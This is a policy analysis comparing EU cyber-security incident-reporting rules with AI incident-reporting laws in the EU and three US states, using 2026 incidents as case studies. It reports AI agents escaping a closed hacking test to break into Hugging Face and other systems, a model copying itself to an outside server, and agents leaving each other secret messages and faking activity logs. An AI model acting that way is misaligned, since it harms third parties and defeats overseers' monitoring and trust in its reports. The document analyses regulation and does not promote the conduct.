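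Cyber laws often require a report before any serious harm has happened. Under NIS2, an incident must be reported if it is capable of causing severe disruption, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, one exploited flaw is enough to require a report. AI laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" the harms listed in the table, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance. That guidance covers high-risk systems but not reports on general-purpose models.

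The three states define a critical safety incident identically, and three of their four categories require actual harm:

- someone's death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- someone's death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage from a catastrophic risk.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

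The 24-hour rule for imminent danger shortens the reporting deadline but doesn't widen this definition, so a dangerous event that fits none of the four categories still isn't reportable.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy before it does anything. The code treats this kind of escape as a cyber security breach, so a signatory would probably have to report it to the AI Office within five days. Under the AI Act's own definition, no report seems to be required, because nobody was harmed. The states would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

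Arnold and Llerena argue that the fourth category reverses the order of reporting and investigation. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model was being deceptive, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of surprising or dangerous capabilities and of security failures, even if no harm resulted.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. An agency that hears about every odd laboratory result may miss the serious ones, and a company that must report whatever its tests uncover has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena partly address these problems by suggesting that companies report events periodically when they are less urgent, and that the law set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

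AI agents also cause a problem for cyber rules that require a malicious attacker. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, for example, depends on a "malicious actor" having exploited a flaw. If an agent exploits it while trying to pass a test, it isn't obvious that anyone was malicious. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The flaw is just as dangerous either way, so regulators should read this requirement broadly.

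### What did OpenAI and Hugging Face owe?

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. According to the software developer Simon Willison's timeline, OpenAI discovered on 19 July that its agents had attacked systems inside the company, and connected this to Hugging Face a day later (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

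The middle column below lists each company's duties as inferred from the laws, assuming that OpenAI's deadlines started on 20 July and that the break-in counts as a serious cyber security breach under the code.

| Company and law | What it owed | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI Act and code | A report to the AI Office by 25 July, unless the act's exemption for testing applies | OpenAI filed a report, on an unknown date |
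| OpenAI, SB 53 | A report to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, if this was a critical safety incident | The office says it was not |
| OpenAI, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Nothing, because neither law was in force | |
| Hugging Face, GDPR | Notification within 72 hours of learning that personal data was affected, unless a risk to people was unlikely | Hugging Face told law enforcement; its announcement mentions no data protection authority |
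| Hugging Face, national cyber law | Possibly a report under France's older rules | Nothing public |
| Maker of the software with the flaw, Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing, because the reporting duty began in September | |

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable, though future incidents may not be. According to the news service MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

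The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, says the model was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has a better argument for the other model, which was unreleased, at least for the period before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. At that point the agents were acting in the real world, although OpenAI had not planned a real-world test.

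Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. This doesn't settle whether it had to, since a cautious company might report anyway. OpenAI may also have acted quickly. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three other organisations, had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). For OpenAI, that would mean within about a day of making the connection. But informing officials is different from filing a formal report with a root cause.

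OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

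**OpenAI and California.** On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena took its three conditions in turn:

1. *The model deceived its developer.* They were unsure, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.
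2. *No test was designed to provoke the deception.* This was arguably true. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but in a closed environment.
3. *The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* They thought this would be the hardest to prove.

In late August, after the hearing, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation using access OpenAI had given them. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that the first condition was met. The state's conclusion is still defensible because of the third condition. But the best evidence took over a month to appear, which shows how hard it is to meet a 15-day deadline when the test depends on an AI's deception.

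The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber security incident at an AI company. That is reasonable as a general policy, but it is strange to leave out an attack on another company by a developer's own agents. A developer can still face legal action over an incident it didn't have to report. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

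Hugging Face's duties as the victim depend mostly on whether the agents reached personal data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Gülen's *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (2024) says that after a breach that year, it notified both law enforcement and data protection agencies. The 2026 disclosure doesn't mention data protection agencies, but the company may have notified them later that year or found that it didn't need to.

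Hugging Face hosts other people's models and data online, so it may be a cloud provider under NIS2. If its main establishment in the EU is in France, where it has an office, the French authorities would supervise it. But France had not yet transposed NIS2, so only the older, narrower French rules applied.

If the same thing happened in February 2027, all three state laws would be in force. The number of mandatory reports would probably not change, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition. Sharing a definition saves companies work, but any gap in it then exists in every state that uses it.

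### Reports that came late or not at all

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. Australia's data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and an agency cannot report one it hasn't noticed. The effects were probably too minor to require a report in California either. The code of practice might have required a report within five days if the breach was serious enough, but that report would have gone to the EU. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information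 with other countries if they have an agreement with it to protect that information. Under such an agreement, the EU could have warned Australia, but it might not have done so.

None of the duties in the table of AI reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim when its AI agents attack someone. Cyber laws have little reason to make attackers notify their victims, since criminals wouldn't obey. But an AI developer has a legal department to help it comply, and it may be able to identify victims from its logs before they notice the attack.

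A duty to notify victims would still depend on developers noticing what their agents do. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack before the developer did. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach only shortly before September, better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline, but the delay is much harder to excuse if the company knew in June.

Two other incidents raise similar doubts about reporting in the EU. Both happened in May 2026:

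- *A German website.* OpenAI's agents took over a dormant site and used it to exchange messages. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The spokesperson's statement is better evidence, but he would not say when the report arrived, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. It could have been months late.
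- *RubyGems.* Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted this online library of software and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report. Whether OpenAI owed one depends partly on whose account is right.

OpenAI has said that the industry lacks an established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to the news site PYMNTS. This is partly true, because the AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require reporting. But the code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, already set deadlines for reporting the most serious cases. In September 2026, the company announced a new internal framework for faster reporting.

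Outsiders can't tell how often incidents go unreported. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymized, isn't due until January 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The payment firm in the earlier example had to file seven reports about one attack, but OpenAI may not have had to file any about the Medicare breach. Merging duplicate reports would therefore not have helped warn the Australian government.

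## Would the same coordination failures recur in frontier AI governance?

Some of the coordination failures would probably recur, but the best documented one, the differences between national versions of NIS2, is the least likely to affect frontier models. Those differences arose because each government had to write and enforce its own version, whereas the AI Act's rules for frontier models are a single text that one office enforces. The other failures depend less on the form of the law.

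| Failure in EU cyber security | Condition that produced it | Is the condition present in frontier AI? | Would the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven national application | Governments write the rules into national law and supervise firms themselves | Not for models in the EU; partly for applications built on them | Unlikely for models, likely for applications |
| Duplicate reporting | One event falls under several laws, each with its own authority | Yes | Likely, but cheap for large developers |
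| Unclear leadership | Governments control their own security, and EU bodies only coordinate | Mainly in a crisis that crosses borders | Partly |
| Distrust over sensitive information | The information would help attackers, and governments doubt one another | Yes, especially between the EU and the US | Likely |
| Laws out of step | Legislators write related laws separately, in different years | Yes, though they copy one another | Partly |

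### Fewer companies, but no common referee

NIS2 covers roughly 160,000 organisations, while frontier AI regulators deal with a few dozen companies. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 of them on 1 September 2026. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS, about 18 models were above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in May 2026, and three of those were also above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used.

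Few companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator can get to know each one and meet with them all to agree on a common form. No authority could do that with thousands of hospitals and water companies. Frontier developers also have lawyers to handle duplicate paperwork, while a small water company may not.

Some of the same people also helped shape the rules in both California and the EU. According to CSIS, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned, and was vice-chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who chaired another of the code's working groups, had supported an earlier Californian bill. Many of the same companies advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS concludes that the rules became similar through these contacts, not because the EU exported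 its own. This helps explain how legislators avoided many differences without a formal coordinator, but they do not have to consult the same people when they next change their laws.

The outlook for AI is worse because no court or commission can make California and the EU agree on what counts as a reportable incident. Within the EU, the Commission can take a member state to court for failing to transpose NIS2. In the US, Congress could override state AI laws, and federal courts can strike them down.

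### Does a regulation prevent uneven application?

The EU mostly avoids uneven national enforcement for frontier models. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't have a strict supervisor in one member state and a lenient one in another.

The AI Act relies on national authorities for most applications, such as software that ranks job applicants (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Each government had until 2 August 2025 to name a *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems on the market, and a *notifying authority*, which approves the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

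Most governments were late. A week before the deadline, the majority were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointments. Six weeks after it, only seven had a single point of contact for the public and other governments, as Kroet (2025), in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance*, reported. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, found this on 17 June 2026:

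- Nine member states had named both authorities.
- Twelve had named one, or had only announced or proposed their choices.
- Six had named neither.

More than ten months after the AI Act's deadline for naming two authorities, 18 governments had still not finished. Transposing NIS2 was a much bigger job, and 19 governments had not satisfied the Commission almost seven months after that deadline. Making the AI Act a regulation rather than a directive doesn't seem to have made governments much quicker at the tasks it left to them.

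The governments that were late with NIS2 weren't always the ones that were late with the AI Act. Belgium and Croatia transposed NIS2 on time but hadn't named either of their AI authorities by June 2026. Ireland, which the Commission took to court over NIS2, was among the first to name its AI authorities.

The exact count is uncertain. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed contact points for only eight countries. It listed none for Denmark, Finland or Hungary, though the Future of Life Institute counts all three as finished. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor, although a law that had been in force for a year named three market surveillance authorities.

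Governments have also chosen very different kinds of authority. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and Italy chose its cyber security agency. Hungary chose its minister for enterprise development, while a draft law in Luxembourg would give the main role to the data protection commission. The Hungarian minister and the Luxembourg commission could easily disagree about the same hiring tool. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and argues that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

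The delays have done limited harm so far because the rules for high-risk applications don't start until December 2027, but the authorities already have some work to do. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the act's bans, such as those on some manipulative systems, was due to begin on August 2, along with a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission expects national authorities to take complaints about violations, so people in a country without such an authority may have nowhere to complain.

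Enforcement could be uneven in the United States too, even where the state laws are worded identically, because the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois will each decide which violations to pursue.

### Could companies shop for a lenient sandbox?

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. The EU has moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

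In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that countries may interpret the act differently in their national sandboxes, because governments started designing them before the Commission had provided detailed rules. A company could then apply to the most lenient sandbox, a practice Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage".

A company would gain only limited benefits from this. A sandbox can't certify that a product complies with the AI Act, but the company receives a report that authorities must take into account favourably when they assess the product. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the act, but other laws still apply, and anyone harmed by the test can sue. Ahern adds that companies may hesitate to show trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors.

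However, there is some demand for sandboxes. Spain's pilot, the first under the act, received 44 applications and accepted 12, including a credit-scoring tool and software that checks job applications. Ahern surveyed governments' preparations in June 2025, when most sandboxes were still being planned, so the divergence is a prediction.

Frontier developers have little reason to care about differences between sandboxes, which mainly help companies prepare high-risk applications for sale and give priority to small firms. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model is more likely to notice the differences than the company that trained the model.

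### Would developers have to report one incident several times?

The same coordination failures would recur if an incident were serious enough. If a developer that had signed the EU's code lost control of a model in 2027 and somebody died as a result, the developer would have to send first reports to five offices: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois, and the AI Office in Brussels. If the incident also disrupted a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report it under NIS2.

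The developer could easily afford the reports. The highest cost small firms gave the European Commission for reporting a cyber incident was €35,000. At that price, five reports would cost €175,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every ten minutes. Staff time could still matter in the first few days, when the engineers needed for the reports might also be trying to contain the model.

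Such reports should also be rare, because the states' thresholds are so high. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet California's threshold. For now, incidents that no law requires anyone to report are a bigger problem than incidents that developers have to report five times.

### Who would lead the response?

The EU has a clearer lead authority for frontier models than for cyber attacks, because the AI Office can give developers binding orders.

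EU cyber security has many bodies and no clear leader. The office leads on frontier AI, but it may not have enough people to use its enforcement powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that about 40 people worked in its AI safety unit. In November, civil society groups wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

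Responsibility is also divided inside the Commission, where separate teams enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis appears in Uuk's October newsletter, points out that a developer's AI Act documents can inform the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires, but can't replace it. Böswald wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. Banks had a similar complaint about DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, which came from different departments.

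In a crisis that crossed borders, it would be much less clear who was in charge. If an American developer's agents disrupted hospitals in Germany and Illinois, the AI Office could order the developer to restrict its model in the EU, German authorities would help the German hospitals, and Illinois would receive a report. None of them could direct the others. The EU has backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US government opposes international regulation. Even if the body were created, it might not have the power to direct a response.

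One practical advantage of AI in a crisis is that a developer running a model on its own servers can switch it off everywhere at once. A flaw in a router, by contrast, may exist on thousands of devices, and each owner has to install the patch. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it studied require a shutdown capability, so in the United States the developer would probably have to decide for itself whether to switch a model off. Switching off the servers wouldn't help if anyone could download the model's weights, or if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

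### Would authorities trust one another with information about models?

Ruohonen traced the dispute over unpatched flaws to a lack of trust between governments and the bodies that might receive the details. Information about frontier models is at least as sensitive. A flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users install the patch, but stolen weights stay useful as long as the model is worth running. Detailed safety test results can also show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards.

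Within the EU, fewer people need to see a developer's report on its model than a report of a product flaw. The flaw report normally has to reach the CSIRT of every country where the product is on sale, whereas the model report goes to the AI Office. Member states therefore have less reason to worry about how securely the others will handle it. Distrust is more likely between the EU and the United States than among member states.

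There has already been one sign of the same coordination failures in frontier AI governance. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked all non-US citizens, including those of allied countries, from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos in April because it could find vulnerabilities in software.

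The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. If its staff found that a model could break into power grids, they might consider the details too sensitive to share with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could then spend weeks looking for a danger that American officials already knew about.

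Companies can also be reluctant to share information. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. These were basic questions, asked months after the first incidents became public.

### Are the AI rules already out of step?

The laws differ less than one might expect because New York and Illinois copied so much from California. The delays are worse for the technical standards meant to explain how to comply with the AI Act.

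A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical specification recognised by the EU, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and then a new one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

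By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead referred developers to the code of practice. The code is a practical substitute, but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives developers the legal presumption of conformity.

The delays matter more for AI than in most fields because the technology changes so quickly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, lists rapid change among the main obstacles to making AI rules fit together. For example, two years after the EU adopted the AI Act's exemption for testing before release, lawyers could not agree on whether it covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

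Cyber security law is less exposed to this problem because NIS2 requires "appropriate" security measures, which can change as attacks change. The AI laws rely partly on fixed thresholds for training compute. If a cheaper training method produced a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk, but California's legislature would have to change the law before the state's frontier rules covered it. EU and California rules could therefore diverge simply because the Commission can act faster than the legislature.

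### Could a developer simply follow the strictest rule?

Developers usually sell the same model worldwide. Arguably, differences between laws hardly matter, because a developer can follow the strictest rule on each point and comply everywhere.

When each law sets a minimum, a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. According to CSIS, the American states generally require developers to keep compliance documents for a model's lifetime plus five years, while the EU requires ten years. A developer can satisfy both by keeping the documents for whichever period ends later. Similarly, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline.

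But developers may have good reasons not to follow the strictest rule. California penalises developers that break their published safety frameworks, so a developer would be safer sending the AI Office a detailed framework and publishing a vaguer one. A developer could also avoid the EU's stricter requirements by not releasing a model in the EU.

The argument fails completely when one law requires what another forbids. For example, a developer might discover before release that its model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. California requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment. If the AI Office ordered it to keep the finding secret until hospitals had fixed the flaws, the developer could not satisfy both requirements by following the stricter one.

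California's law would probably avoid this problem because it lets developers redact documents to protect public safety, cyber security, trade secrets or US national security, so the company could leave the finding out of its public summary. Developers may also redact text to comply with federal or state law, but the exception doesn't mention foreign law. The company would therefore have to justify the redaction on public safety grounds instead of citing the EU's order. If the state's attorney general disagreed about the danger, the company could face a penalty in California for following that order.

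Export controls could cause a conflict that is harder to escape. An order as broad as the one in June 2026 would largely keep a model off the European market, so the Commission would have little reason to test it. A narrower order might let European customers use the model but bar foreign officials from the version without safeguards. The Commission might need that version to find out what the model can do, and could demand access to it. It could ask American experts to run the tests, but they might not be allowed to share the results. The developer would then have to break one government's rules, withdraw the model from the EU or persuade one government to give way.

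## Can shared reporting, definitions and standards be carried over?

A common form for reporting incidents would probably work well for frontier AI, while a common portal would add little. Common standards would help only if they arrived much faster than the EU's have. Because these remedies connect the laws and leave them all in force, they can reduce duplicate work but can't help a developer when one government forbids what another requires.

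### One portal, seven reports

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under the proposal, ENISA would build a single-entry point where firms would file incident reports, and the portal would pass each report to the right national authorities. CENTR, an association of internet domain registries, says in its *EU policy update November 2025* (2025) that the portal would cover NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, the CER Directive and the EU's digital identity regulation.

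In its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission promised that this plan would make "no substantive changes" to the reporting duties and would not change which authorities receive reports. Only the GDPR's deadline would move, from 72 to 96 hours. The Commission could also adopt a common EU form for data breaches.

The table shows how much each step would save the payment firm from the earlier example, which must send seven reports after a ransomware attack. The last column shows the result if all three laws used one form and required reports 24 hours, 72 hours and about a month after the firm discovers the attack.

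| | Now | With the Commission's portal | With aligned deadlines and one form as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to file | 3 | 2, or 1 if ENISA merges the portal with the Cyber Resilience Act's platform | 1 |
| Reports due | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Authorities that receive them | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Due in the first week, by hour | 9, 54, 81, 82, 102 | 9, 54, 81, 102, 106 | 24, 54, 72 |

The portal alone removes one or two of the places where the firm has to send reports, but it doesn't reduce the number of reports. The firm could reuse some of the information it had already entered, but its staff would still have to track every deadline. The longer GDPR deadline gives them an extra day for one report, but it also moves the GDPR further from the 72 hours that the other laws use.

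Aligned deadlines and a common form would remove three reports. One of the remaining four is a separate early warning at hour 54, because the firm doesn't find the flaw in its app until hour 30. Legislators would probably want to keep that warning because an exploited flaw in a more widely used product can endanger thousands of other users.

Even then, staff would have to check the attack against three different thresholds. If they decided it was reportable under only two of the laws, they would need to be able to justify that to the third authority. Shared thresholds would remove this work too, but would also change which incidents each authority hears about.

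DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, noticed the same limits. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), it welcomed the portal but warned that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". It asked for one form, aligned deadlines and a portal that also covers the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

### Why governments rejected the EU portal

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the plan in a joint paper in March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They made three main arguments:

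- A central portal would bring together sensitive information from 27 countries, which would make it a tempting target.
- Companies trust their national CSIRTs, which help them during an attack as well as collecting reports.
- Most organisations operate in one country or a few, so an EU portal would complicate reporting for the majority.

The security argument is weaker than it looks. The Commission had replied to similar concerns a month earlier, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). After two technical workshops, it concluded that ENISA could build the portal without storing the reports centrally and could connect existing national platforms to it. Governments had already accepted a central platform under the Cyber Resilience Act for reports of exploited flaws. Those reports are often more useful to an attacker than a bank's account of an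 incident it has contained.

The argument about trust is more convincing, at least where the national system works well. But France, the Netherlands and Spain, three of the six governments, hadn't yet transposed NIS2 when they wrote that "operational and efficient national structures are already in place". The six also wanted the EU to align deadlines, forms and definitions before building anything, yet the compromise they proposed would have left the laws unchanged.

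The governments largely got what they wanted. The Council, which represents them, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each member state would have its own entry point, alongside an EU information point.

An earlier draft, the Council's May amendments to the European Commission's text, describes how this could work. A company would describe an incident to ENISA's information point, which would determine which reporting duties apply and direct the company to the right national portal. The information point couldn't accept reports or collect anything that identifies the company. Each national portal would let a company send one notification to all the relevant authorities in that country.

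The two plans would differ little for the payment firm, because it reports in one country. The hospital company, which operates in four, would file its twelve NIS2 reports through one portal under the Commission's plan and four under the Council's. The May draft asked governments to design their portals to work together, but said only that governments "should aim" to make cross-border reports easier.

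National portals could also cost more than a single EU one. The Commission estimated that ENISA would need €6 million to build the EU portal, €500,000 for each additional law and eight staff to maintain it. A national platform for only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, they would spend between about €4 million and €40 million and need 54 to 108 staff. However, the Commission had an interest in making its own plan look cheap, and some countries already have a platform. Pisonero reports in *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that Estonia suggested sharing the cost by developing one open-source tool for everyone.

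In its comments on the European Commission's proposal, Denmark said it would have preferred a stronger mandate to simplify. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. But Germany's vote is weak evidence of its view on incident reporting. Germany had supported national entry points, and its complaints included the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

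The package also changes the rules for training AI on personal data, so a dispute about cookies or privacy can hold up the reporting rules. The Council and the European Parliament can't start talks until Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl says Parliament expects to do in February 2027. That date may slip. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions in its largest group, the EPP.

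Companies will therefore wait years for any portal. If the law took effect in July 2027 and kept the timetable in the May draft, they would have to start using the national portals in January 2029, or a year later if the system wasn't ready.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act's platform shows

ENISA already runs one reporting portal, the Cyber Resilience Act's platform, which opened on schedule in September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes how a company uses it:

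1. An employee registers on the platform and selects the CSIRT of the country where the company has its main establishment.
2. The employee says whether the report concerns an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and the form changes accordingly.
3. For the later reports, the form carries over information that the company has already entered.

One report covers a whole corporate group, even one with subsidiaries in ten member states. A company that sells routers across the EU can therefore file one notification instead of 27.

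ENISA published the reporting platform's address only the day before the launch, so companies couldn't practise on the live system, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. Companies also can't connect their own software to the platform, so they have to enter each report by hand. A company that selects the wrong CSIRT may have to resubmit its report.

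These are minor problems for a new system, and the platform is good evidence that ENISA can open a portal on time. It is weaker evidence that ENISA could run one for five laws, because the Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation with one set of triggers and deadlines, and ENISA could design the form around them. It could not have done that for NIS2, since each country can define some details differently. It is also too early to tell whether the platform has led companies to report more flaws, as ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until 2028.

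The platform could still reduce some overlap with NIS2. Under the May draft of the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer's report of a severe incident would also count as its NIS2 report if it contained the information NIS2 requires. This would avoid a second report without requiring a new portal.

### Would a portal help frontier developers?

A transatlantic portal for AI incidents would save developers little work. In the worst case described earlier, a developer would have to send first reports to five offices in Europe and the United States. A portal would reduce those five reports to one, but such incidents should be very rare. There is also no agency with a mandate from both the EU and the American states to run it.

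The developer could instead fill in one form and send it to all five offices. Each office would keep its own copy under its own confidentiality rules, so there would be no central store to attack. The offices would only need to agree on the form and accept some information that their own laws don't require.

A portal makes more sense inside the EU, where an AI incident can also fall under cyber laws. In the earlier blackout example, the company that makes the grid-balancing software would report the exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act and the harm under the AI Act. The Commission left the AI Act out of its proposed portal. Adding it, as DIGITALEUROPE suggests, would let the company file both reports in one place, although the reports would still have different deadlines and recipients.

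AI regulators could also copy ENISA's plan to let anyone voluntarily report *near misses* on its platform. These are events that could have led to an incident but didn't. A cautious developer would then have somewhere to report an escaped model that engineers deleted in time, though developers who didn't want to disclose such events wouldn't have to.

### Could regulators agree on what an incident is?

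In 2024, ENISA and its American counterpart, CISA, compared NIS2's reporting rules with recommendations from the US Department of Homeland Security. The OECD lists the six areas they compared, which also work as a checklist for frontier AI.

| Area | The EU's code and the three state laws | What would align them |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | The code includes serious security breaches; the states mostly require death, injury or enormous damage | New legislation in each state |
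| Timelines and triggers | 2 to 15 days under the code; 72 hours or 15 days in the states | Little, if developers file by the earliest deadline |
| Contents | The code asks for causes and updates; the states for little more than a date and a short description | A common form |
| Reporting mechanism | Five offices | An agreement to accept the same form |
| Aggregation | California will publish an anonymised annual summary | Shared categories, so that officials can compare totals |
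| Public disclosure | California keeps individual reports confidential | An agreement on who may share what |

Officials could do much of this without changing the law, but changing the definition of an incident, which matters most, would require a legal change. Even a perfect common reporting form would not have led to a report to California about the break-in at Hugging Face, because the state's threshold didn't require one.

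The ENISA and CISA comparison also shows that listing differences does not by itself remove them. The OECD calls the comparison a "first step" and mentions no rule that either side changed as a result. The American half of the comparison consisted of recommendations, and the federal reporting rule is still unfinished.

The EU has found it hard to align even its own laws, and the legislators who wrote them have put off the hardest part. The May draft would give the Commission six months to report on common definitions, thresholds and deadlines for five laws. ENISA would then have until 18 months after the law took effect to finish non-binding guidelines. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the Council's final position in similar terms, as "provisions towards a harmonised framework".

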